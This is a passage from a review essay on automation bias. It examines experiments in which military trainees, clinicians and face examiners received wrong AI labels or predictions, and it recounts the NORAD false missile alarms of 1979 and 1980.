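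Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees trusted what they saw over the labels, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. This is plausible, but the trainees' own judgement was poor in the camera clips, and they still did poorly when the labels were correct. Some may have mistaken the camera for a rifle, which a label could have corrected. Others may have seen the camera clearly but thought the person's approach was hostile, and an object label doesn't show whether an approach is hostile.

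In the second set of clips, trainees made the right decision about 95 percent of the time, which left almost no room for correct labels to improve accuracy. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. For the sharper clips in the first set, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error ranged from a one-third decrease in the odds of a correct decision to a one-half increase.

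### One cue shared by eight people

Participants in these experiments decided alone, whereas several people may review a real target. Those reviewers are a much weaker check if they have all seen the same machine output, and Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*.

Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets that showed a landscape from a drone flying at 25 metres. When an object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI classified the object as a target and blue if it did not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target", and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They knew the AI was imperfect. To increase the workload, the researchers darkened the scene in half of the blocks to resemble night.

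The participants answered separately, and Baker and colleagues later calculated the majority vote of every possible group, including 24,310 groups of eight. The table shows how often the majority was right in the dark scenes.

| Group size | AI marker right | AI marker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 91.7% | 46.5% |
| Eight people | 99.0% | 42.6% |

Larger groups were more accurate when the marker was right but less accurate when it was wrong. With a wrong marker, a group of eight was correct less than half the time.

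Across all the dark scenes, individuals were right 84.5 percent of the time. If eight such people made mistakes independently, their majority would be right 98.6 percent of the time. The actual majority was right 89.4 percent of the time, so voting produced only about a third of the improvement expected from independent mistakes.

The shared marker can account for almost all of this loss. The results imply that the marker was wrong for about one object in six, and that individuals were right about 93 percent of the time when it was right and 43.5 percent when it was wrong. If eight people see the same marker but otherwise err independently, their majority will almost always be right when the marker is right, but only 36 percent of the time when it is wrong. The average over all objects is 89 percent, almost exactly what Baker and colleagues found. The wrong marker had the same effect as the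 camouflage netting that misled seven analysts in an earlier example.

It is less clear that the participants relied on the marker too much. Someone who always copied it would have been right about 83 percent of the time, nearly as often as the average participant. Every object had a marker, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done in the dark without one. Participants' low accuracy when the marker was wrong is good evidence that it influenced them, but not that they trusted it more than its accuracy warranted.

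When the marker was wrong, people's confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.158). They were right about 31 percent of the time when their confidence was lowest, 40 percent when it was medium and 58 percent when it was highest. Giving confident people more weight in the vote therefore raised the accuracy of an eight-person group only from 42.6 to 54.4 percent. Baker and colleagues describe this as a collapse in people's ability to judge their own decisions. They report the correlation only for wrong markers, so it is hard to tell how well people judged their decisions when the marker was right.

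If an operator has already seen a false label, a supervisor may learn little by asking how sure the operator is, because the label may have made the operator both wrong and sure.

Baker and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by recording electrical activity from the scalp. They trained a separate classifier for each participant on the signals that came after the marker appeared and before the person pressed a button. They then replaced the participants' votes with the classifiers' outputs, giving more weight to those with higher confidence scores. When the marker was wrong, groups of eight were right 68.3 percent of the time with this method, compared with 42.6 percent with an ordinary majority vote. The best person in each group was still more accurate, at 82.6 percent, but nobody could have identified that person in advance.

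The most useful signals came about 0.27 seconds after the marker appeared, mostly from sensors near the visual areas of the brain. Even when people followed a wrong marker, their average brain response differed between targets and non-targets. Baker and colleagues conclude that the visual system registered the object correctly and that the marker interfered with a later stage of the decision. If so, some operators who approve a false label have in a sense seen the evidence against it. But all wrongly marked targets had blue markers and all wrongly marked non-targets had red ones, so the brain may have been responding partly to the colour.

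The method looks less impressive across all the dark scenes, which matters because an operator does not know in advance which markers are wrong. Over all objects, groups of eight were 91.4 percent accurate using the brain signals, 91.1 percent using a vote weighted by stated confidence, and 93.3 percent using both. The brain signals did better than the confidence-weighted vote when the marker was wrong but lost most of that advantage when it was right.

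All of this took place offline, after the experiment. No operator received a warning based on brain signals, and no real team discussed a target. The 11.7 million simulated team decisions come from only 17 people, so the very small *p*-values provide little evidence about whether other operators would behave the same way.

### Approving a strike

In most of these tests, participants identified an object or judged whether a person was a threat. In the largest study, they decided whether to approve an attack. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system that the military uses in targeting, and participants assessed strikes based on intelligence from either human officers or the AI.

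*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants in the experiments were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The legal and ethical literature often assumes the opposite, that people will approve whatever such a system recommends. The preference for human officers disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract, quoted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), makes the slightly weaker claim that explanations reduced the aversion to AI and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

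Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study, but this one has a far larger sample than the other military experiments, and its participants were military personnel using a realistic interface. A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Participants who had heard public criticism of AI targeting might well have been more careful than they would be during a long shift.

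A more basic problem is that the finding doesn't show that people could tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. It only shows how they treated the same kind of recommendation from different sources. They may simply have shifted their decision criterion, approving fewer correct recommendations as well as fewer false ones.

The comparison with human officers also does not rule out automation bias as defined earlier, because people could rely on the AI more than its accuracy warrants and rely on the officers even more. The finding does count against the narrower claim that people defer to a recommendation because it comes from a machine.

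More detailed explanations made participants as willing to act on the AI's intelligence as on an officer's, which is an improvement only if the AI's intelligence is reliable enough to justify this. According to another comment on Schneier's post, participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data for each strike. These could help expose a mistake if they were independent, but not if they all came from the same faulty detection.

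### Why the findings conflict

The five studies differ in so many ways that their results are less contradictory than they appear.

| Study | When people judged | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Before the advice and again after it | Changes to the first answer | People followed wrong AI advice 8% (cadets) or 18% (civilians) of the time |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Before the advice and again after it | Accuracy | Random advice lowered accuracy by about 20% |
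| Baker and colleagues | With the AI marker on the screen | Accuracy | Most people followed wrong markers |
| Dobos and colleagues | With AI labels on the screen | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire | Labels had no detectable effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | After receiving the intelligence | Approval of strikes | People approved fewer strikes when the source was AI |

People may resist a wrong label better if they judge the picture first, but the order can't explain all the results. Those who judge first have their own answer to compare with the machine's, and might want to defend it. The cadets' results fit this idea, and so does the poor performance of the people who saw a coloured marker from the start. But the participants in the simulated drone strikes also judged first and still gave up many correct answers, while the Australian trainees had the labels in front of them and took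 little notice. None of the studies tested the effect of order directly by giving the same task to one group in each order.

Time and visibility explain more. Baker and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds to identify an object in the dark, where the coloured marker was probably the clearest thing in view. The Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds, and the scene was visible throughout. The easy aircraft rounds also showed everything needed to find the answer, though only for a few seconds. People seem to rely on a machine most when their own evidence is weak, which is often reasonable. But the conditions that weaken the operator's evidence, such as darkness or a distant camera, may also make the software more likely to be wrong.

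The workload explanation is still partly a guess. Participants in the virtual-reality task were slower and less accurate in dim light, but Baker and colleagues report the effect of wrong markers only for the dark scenes. Without a daylight comparison, nobody can say how much of the effect came from workload.

In *Black Box Warfare*, people judged reports about a target instead of watching it themselves. When people can't check a claim, its source is one of the few things they can go by, so it makes sense that they treated AI and human sources differently and that the difference shrank when they received more information about the target. The Australian trainees could look at the stranger themselves, so they didn't have to decide whether to trust the software.

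Higher stakes can make people more cautious about machines. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research showing this, and the reluctance to approve AI-recommended strikes was strongest when the expected collateral damage was high. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey in which senior US officers were also more willing to trust AI for non-lethal purposes. But the survey measured attitudes, and the deaths in all of the experiments were imaginary. Caution about killing also protects against only some errors. It gives an operator a reason to question a false "launcher" label, but not a screen on which the software has not marked a real launcher.

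Much of the remaining conflict comes from what the researchers measured. Suppose software labels 100 vehicles "launcher" and 10 of the labels are wrong. Operators can't tell which, and they approve 80 percent of the labels. When the same labels come from a human analyst, they approve 90 percent. Researchers who compared the two sources would report algorithm aversion, while those who counted mistakes in the same behaviour would report that operators accepted eight of the software's ten false labels, which looks like automation bias.

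If an explanation then raised approval of the software's labels to 90 percent, the aversion would disappear, but operators would approve one more false label. To find out whether the explanation helped, researchers would need to know which labels were wrong and compare how often operators approved wrong labels with how often they approved right ones.

Taken together, the experiments give some support to the concern that a wrong label can mislead people who have little time and a poor view, but not to the broader idea that soldiers will approve anything a machine recommends. The Israeli results are the best evidence on how military personnel feel about acting on AI intelligence, but the studies with a known right answer are better evidence on whether operators catch errors.

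### What kind of error the participants saw

Across the five studies, researchers varied whether the advice was right, where it came from, how well tested it was, how much detail came with it, or the stakes, but never how consistent the false output was. The wrong output was always a simple verdict, such as a friendly or enemy aircraft or a red or blue marker. A single verdict has no other parts to contradict, so people could find the mistake only by comparing the verdict with the picture or with their own first answer.

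The experiments therefore show how people respond to false outputs that carry no internal sign of a fault. They can't show whether people would have done better if a label had flickered or a box hadn't fit the object. The advice in the simulated drone strikes was random from one decision to the next, but it wasn't inconsistent within a decision, because the participant had a single opinion to accept or reject each time.

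The experiments also tested only some kinds of mistake. The aircraft test, for instance, could record commission errors but not omission errors, because when people received no advice, they gave one answer and moved on to the next aircraft.

Baker and colleagues propose comparing an AI that makes consistent errors with one that makes intermittent errors. Depending on the design, this could test something different from the hypothesis here. Participants might learn to expect errors from an AI that is wrong about every object of a certain type, whereas a marker that switches between red and blue over one object is a warning about that object alone.

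## Studies of clinicians and face examiners given wrong AI results

Few participants in the targeting experiments identified objects in images for a living, whereas radiologists and pathologists often do so for decades. A biopsy or years of follow-up can show whether their readings were right. If experience protects people against plausible machine errors, that protection should be evident in these clinicians' results.

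### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Later work usually builds on *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

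When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they did so 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 percent of the time, respectively, so even the very experienced group got most of these cases wrong. That group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, a summary from the journal's publisher.

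The drop from 80 percent probably overstates the harm of wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions raise accuracy. Radiologists given no suggestion would probably have scored somewhere between the two results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the experiment measured responses to simulated advice, not to a deployed tool. The ten correct suggestions at the start served to make the system credible, much as a good test record would.

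The interface could also display a heatmap over the image. If the highlighted area fitted the wrong category, the radiologists saw a false output whose two parts agreed. But the experiment only compared right suggestions with wrong ones, and did not test whether consistent outputs affected the radiologists differently from inconsistent ones.

### How far experience helps

Two newer studies found stronger protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had wrongly marked something, such as a looping vessel, as an aneurysm.

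Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The estimates were deliberately wrong in about half of the readings. The trainees classed as advanced had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

| Study | What the figures show | Least experienced | Most experienced |
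|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct category, with right and then wrong AI | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues (aneurysms) | Healthy vessels rated "certainly" clear, without AI and then with a false AI finding | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct decision on what to do next, with right and then wrong AI | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |

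The aneurysm result for the most experienced group comes from three people, so it can't establish that specialists are immune to the software's errors. Immunity is still plausible, because someone who has seen hundreds of looping vessels knows how they differ from an aneurysm and can recognise the software's mistake as a familiar one.

The trainees had an easier task in one respect, because they read written descriptions of the scans and didn't have to interpret images. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the description contained the evidence against it, and the trainees only had to know what that evidence implied. The less experienced trainees seem to have noticed some of the conflict between the description and the estimate. On a scale of 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 when it was right and 3 when it was wrong, but they still often followed the wrong estimates.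 Advanced trainees' confidence fell from 5 to 1.

Inexperienced readers also gained the most from AI assistance. In the aneurysm study, they found 69 percent of the real aneurysms without the software and all of them with it. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, found that AI assistance raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points for junior trainees, 4.3 for senior trainees and only 1.6 for consultants, though the consultants' gain could be due to chance. According to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, the gain and the risk are concentrated in the same group. A hospital that kept the software from beginners to protect them from its mistakes would therefore also lose most of the software's benefit.

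### When radiologists overturned the machine more often

In many screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) replaced the first reader with AI in half of the cases. Four radiologists then acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw the first reader's marks as plain boxes, which looked the same for human and AI readers, and could accept, dismiss or add to them. In a random half of the cases, they also learned whether the first reader was human or AI.

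After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI as when it came from a human. This seems to contradict Dratsch and colleagues, but much of the difference may come from the kinds of mistakes the AI and the human readers made. The radiologists dismissed 63 percent of the AI's false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits, which are easy to recognise. They dismissed 46 percent of those over tiny deposits and only 21 percent of those over benign masses, which can look much more like cancer. Human first readers probably made fewer mistakes that were easy to spot, so their errors may have been harder to correct, whatever the second readers thought of AI.

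Experienced readers may therefore be good at filtering out errors that only a machine would make, but much worse at filtering out plausible ones. Calcium deposits and masses were marked with the same kind of box, so the difference came from the image, not the display.

The second readers had also received a page on the AI's accuracy and common failures. They corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1 percent of cases when they knew which cases came from the AI, and in 13.6 percent when they did not. This comparison was randomised, so it is better evidence of a change in attitude than the doubled odds. Knowing an AI's weaknesses may not always help. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

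Suspicion also led second readers to dismiss a cancer that the AI had correctly marked in 13 readings. Final decisions were less accurate when the AI was the first reader (80.8 percent) than when a person was (85.0 percent), because the AI raised more false alarms and the second readers didn't remove them all. At least one author is affiliated with the software's maker.

### Pathologists' estimates under time pressure

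When a judgement is a matter of degree, a wrong output can shift a person's answer part of the way towards the wrong value. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

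The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7 percent, a participant who had been right without the AI ended up wrong along with it. In another 29, a participant changed from wrong to right with correct AI advice. The AI thus did slightly more harm than good by this measure, although it brought estimates closer to the true values on average.

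As in the cadets' aircraft test, the total includes many cases in which wrong advice could not have overturned a correct judgement, so the rate among the other cases must be higher than 7 percent. But some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway, because people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured *anchoring*, the pull of a number that a person has seen on the person's own estimate. One common measure is

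weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist's first estimate is 20 percent, the AI's estimate is 40 percent and the pathologist settles on 30, the weight is 0.5. The pathologist has moved only halfway toward the AI's estimate but has still crossed the 25 percent line. An operator can compromise similarly when estimating a target's position or the number of people in a building, but not when approving or rejecting a "launcher" label.

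In a model fitted to all the estimates, the participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Giving similar weight to two equally good, independent estimates is sensible, so these figures alone don't show bias. Participants gave the AI's estimate much less weight when it was further from the truth than their own (0.30, compared with 0.74 when it was closer). This suggests they could recognise poor advice to some extent, but it still appeared to influence them.

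Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. Participants abandoned a correct judgement equally often with and without it, in 19 of 280 estimates each. Their average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but errors varied so much within each group of 19 that the difference could easily be due to chance. Better evidence is that participants moved further towards the AI overall with the countdown, with an average reliance of 0.54 instead of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

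More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The model predicts a difference of about 0.18 between people with under 5 years' experience and those with over 15. However, only two participants had under 5 years' experience, and lower reliance means ignoring good advice as well as bad.

### Nurses who did not recognise wrong predictions

The earlier picture tests suggested that people could correct many machine errors because people and machines tend to fail on different cases. A nursing study at Ohio State University shows how that advantage can disappear once people see the machine's answer. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They rated their concern for each patient, and the researchers scored how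 well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases.

For some cases, participants saw only the patient's data. For others, they also saw an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or both. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 percent better when the predictions were most correct and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

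Nurses working on their own easily handled some of the cases that misled the algorithm. When shown a wrong prediction, they consistently rated emergencies as non-emergencies and vice versa. Follow-up analyses suggested that they did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. Morey and colleagues conclude that the prediction had changed how the nurses thought about the patient, and that they had not simply handed the decision to the AI or stopped trying.

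This study comes closer than the others to testing an inconsistent output. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance fell sharply even when the explanatory data beside a wrong prediction did not support it. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overrode any influence the annotations had.

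A visible conflict between two parts of an output may therefore do little to alert people to an error if one part is a bold verdict and the other takes effort to interpret. This counts against the simple version of the hypothesis, that inconsistency alone is enough. But an annotated heart rate that fits poorly with a risk score is a much subtler conflict than a label that flickers between "truck" and "launcher". Most participants were undergraduates, so the study is better evidence about people learning a profession than about experts.

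### Face search and the resembling stranger

The benign masses that radiologists failed to dismiss looked like cancer by chance, whereas face search software selects faces for their resemblance. It converts a photograph of an unknown person into a list of numbers describing the face, compares it with every face in a database and returns the most similar ones. A human examiner then decides whether any of them is the same person.

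As an invented example, suppose a database contains a million people and a stranger's photograph has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the similarity threshold. A search will then return about ten strangers. If the wanted person isn't in the database, every face on the list is wrong, yet these are the people out of a million who most resemble the target. In a larger database, the closest false match will usually look even more like the target.

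*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of this kind from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by about 20 percentage points. Years of practice had apparently not helped the officers, possibly because they rarely learned whether their decisions were right. The examiners' advantage could come from their training, from selecting people with a talent for faces, or from both.

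In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, sometimes after showing them a decision that the faces did or did not belong to the same person. The decision shifted their ratings by about one step on the response scale, whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. It moved their decision criterion, so a "same person" decision made them more willing to accept both true and false matches, but it did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones.

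The volunteers were not trained examiners, who might resist such a verdict better. But if the result also holds for examiners, they could study a pair of faces as carefully as before and still accept more false matches, so asking them to look harder would not solve the problem.

### When machine errors become rare

In most of these experiments, the machine had a far higher error rate than a good system would. In ordinary work, an operator might see hundreds of correct labels for every wrong one, and people miss more targets when targets are rare (the *low-prevalence effect*). This effect seems to come largely from a shift in the decision criterion, meaning that people who seldom find a target become less willing to report a doubtful case.

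*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared two readings of 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. In the original screening, where nearly all women are healthy, radiologists recalled 61 percent of the women with cancer and 2 percent of the healthy ones. When three other radiologists read the same images as a set in which half the women had cancer, they recalled 81 percent of the women with cancer and 33 percent of the healthy ones.

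Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously lowered their threshold. But prevalence can't explain everything. The original radiologists also knew about past biopsies and reported symptoms. Their sensitivity score *d′*, calculated from the published figures, was about 2.4, compared with 1.3 for the study radiologists, so they were better at telling the two groups apart as well as more reluctant to recall anyone.

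The same shift could affect an operator looking for rare machine errors. The second readers studied by Sossavi and colleagues corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings and overturned 68 of 1,314 right ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.6. Suppose an operator with that *d′* reviews 1,000 labels, of which 10 are wrong. With a neutral criterion, the operator would catch about 8 of the wrong labels but also reject about 210 correct ones, which few units would tolerate. An operator cautious enough to reject only 20 correct labels would catch only about 3 of the wrong ones.

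The operator in this example sees as well and works as diligently as before. Rejecting fewer labels may even be the right policy if each false rejection is harmful. An improvement in the software can therefore lower the share of its errors that people catch. The total number missed may still fall, because the software makes fewer errors. If errors dropped from 100 in 1,000 labels to 10 and the share caught dropped from 80 to 30 percent, the number missed would fall from 20 to 7.

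Overall accuracy can hide which kind of error is rare. The aneurysm paper estimates that if 2 percent of patients have an aneurysm, only about one in nine AI findings is real, even with software that detects 91 percent of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5 percent of healthy patients. Correct alarms would be rare, so reviewers might learn to dismiss the AI's findings. A detector that searches long stretches of road for a few launchers could produce the same imbalance.

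Radiologists can also be misled when the software marks nothing. After a six-week break, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had their radiologists read the mammograms again with commercial AI. In their individual readings, the radiologists withdrew 168 earlier suspicions and added 6. Most of the withdrawals were correct, but 57 were for women who had cancer. After discussion between two radiologists, they missed 39 cancers with AI that they had found earlier, and found 16 that they had missed earlier.

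The radiologists withdrew about a quarter of the suspicions they had based on one sign of cancer, such as a mass, but only 2 to 6 percent of those based on three or more. An operator who has noticed one odd thing about a truck may likewise dismiss the suspicion when the software draws no box around the truck.

### From the clinic to targeting

Professional experience seems to help people most when they have learned to recognise the kind of mistake the machine makes. More experienced student pilots handled false readings better, and West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians. But the passport officers' results suggest that time in a job helps less than knowing which errors to expect.

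Radiologists can often learn from their mistakes because biopsies and later scans reveal some of them. A drone operator may never learn whether a vehicle was a truck, particularly if a strike destroyed it and nobody inspected the site. Ten years of such work could therefore provide less useful experience than two years of radiology. The clinical results probably overestimate how much seniority helps targeting staff, unless someone checks their decisions and tells them the outcome.

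Clinicians in these studies also worked quickly, so time pressure is only a limited difference between them and operators. The study radiologists took an average of 21 seconds to decide on a mammogram without AI and 13 seconds with it. In the aneurysm study, the software cut the average reading time from 179 seconds to 136. An operator may have a similar amount of time or much longer, depending on the mission. Much of this software is meant to speed up decisions, but that leaves less time in which a person might notice something wrong.

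Clinicians also have a safe way to act on doubt, such as ordering another scan. But two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they didn't believe, for fear of legal trouble. The follow-up would usually take some of the patient's time and cause some worry. An operator who felt the same pressure to act on a "launcher" label could kill the people in the truck, although operators can sometimes wait and look again too.

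The false findings in the clinical experiments came from ordinary anatomy, weaknesses in the software or researchers changing a number, so experienced readers could rely on differences they had seen before. Unlike a tumour, an opponent can study the software and build a decoy without those differences, then replace it once operators learn to recognise it.

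## Accident investigations of false warnings and sensor readings

Unlike experimenters, who choose the false output and know the right answer from the start, accident investigators have to work out both afterwards. But the people they study believed the danger was real, and some had only minutes to decide whether a war had begun. In five of the six cases in this section, a machine gave a false warning or reading. In the sixth, the machine's data were largely correct, but the crew misread them. None of these systems used modern AI, but all turned sensor data into warnings, identities or limits that people acted on.

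### A training attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. It was a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning system. The system automatically passed such warnings to other command centres, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a set of White House papers, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter.

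Brown says that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the scenario was false. He doesn't describe it in detail, but its parts were probably consistent with each other, since engineers write such scenarios to resemble a real attack.

The independent evidence came from satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and from radars, which track missiles in flight. The screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed discrepancies in less than a minute, and NORAD's staff began to notice them after about a minute. A conference of senior officers judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

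According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, ten fighters took off anyway, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him on board.

Test software was running on NORAD's computers when its simulated attack moved to the regular display, and NORAD could never reproduce exactly how this happened. Press reports at the time blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. That account also omits that NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing and that its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

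Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar computer processed a simulated target as real on 5 March, and an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position on 6 March.

Staff recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted. Before the 6 March test, all participants had received 72 hours' notice and joined an open telephone line. The false data may have looked as convincing as the November attack, but they knew a test was under way.

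### Missile counts that kept changing

The next serious alarm came on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. That day, a faulty chip in the communications equipment began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, so different command posts received different numbers.

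Declassified military records allow a fairly exact timeline, although they disagree on some details.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles from submarines |
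| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a conference of duty officers |
| 24 | The Pentagon brings in more senior officers |
| 26 | A flying command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 32 | The conference ends |

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater report that Air Force staff told them all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The staff gave three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. Two of these reasons concern inconsistency, so the interviews provide direct testimony that an inconsistent output can help people recognise an error. We can't tell from the interviews whether the officers would have doubted a consistent output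 just as quickly.

SAC's crews started their engines because the duty officer had instructions to alert them at any sign of an attack, even before consulting independent evidence. SAC later changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the officer would first compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors.

How much SAC could check for itself depended on the type of missile. All four command posts received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, but only NORAD received data directly from the radars that tracked land-based missiles. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, its officers could check the satellite data themselves but had to ask NORAD about the radar data.

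NORAD's answer was useful because the fault did not affect NORAD's own displays, which correctly showed no attack. But NORAD could not see the messages it was sending, so it could tell SAC that its screen was wrong but could not explain why. Engineers later added a display of outgoing messages and changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning.

On 6 June, three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. SAC's crews started their engines again. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, says that officers resolved this alarm without a threat assessment conference, a meeting of senior officers like the one held on 3 June. GAO wrongly lists a conference for 6 June.

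The evidence that the famous 46-cent chip caused the error is mixed. Hart and Goldwater say that the 6 June test reproduced the error, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again. The National Security Archive suggests that Brown may have meant later attempts. In any case, a faulty chip could produce what looked like an attack warning only because the messages used to test the line had the same format as real warnings and nobody checked the outgoing messages.

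A story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, may also belong to this incident. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that an aide woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, he got a third call saying that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates attributed the false warning to exercise tapes. The Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

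June seems more likely, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. and the fault put twos in place of zeros, which produced numbers like 2,200. The figure of 250 doesn't fit that pattern, so Gates or Brzezinski may have misremembered it or merged the two alarms.

### Did the realistic attack take longer to expose?

The two alarms look like a natural test of whether consistent errors are harder to catch, and the result is the opposite of what that hypothesis predicts. Officers settled the matter in less than six minutes in 1979, when the screens showed a coherent attack, but in 1980, when the numbers were erratic, the alarm took 32 minutes to end.

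The comparison isn't fair, though. In 1980 the false missiles kept disappearing and reappearing on other screens, so there was no obvious moment to declare the alarm over. Ending an alarm also takes longer than recognising an error, and the officers said they had recognised the error within minutes. Hart and Goldwater say the late conference was held to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. In both years, checking sensor data that had not passed through the fault exposed the error. The two incidents therefore show the value of independent evidence but provide little evidence of whether consistency delayed anyone.

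Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views fit the record, since crews and aircraft did move but nobody came close to ordering a launch.

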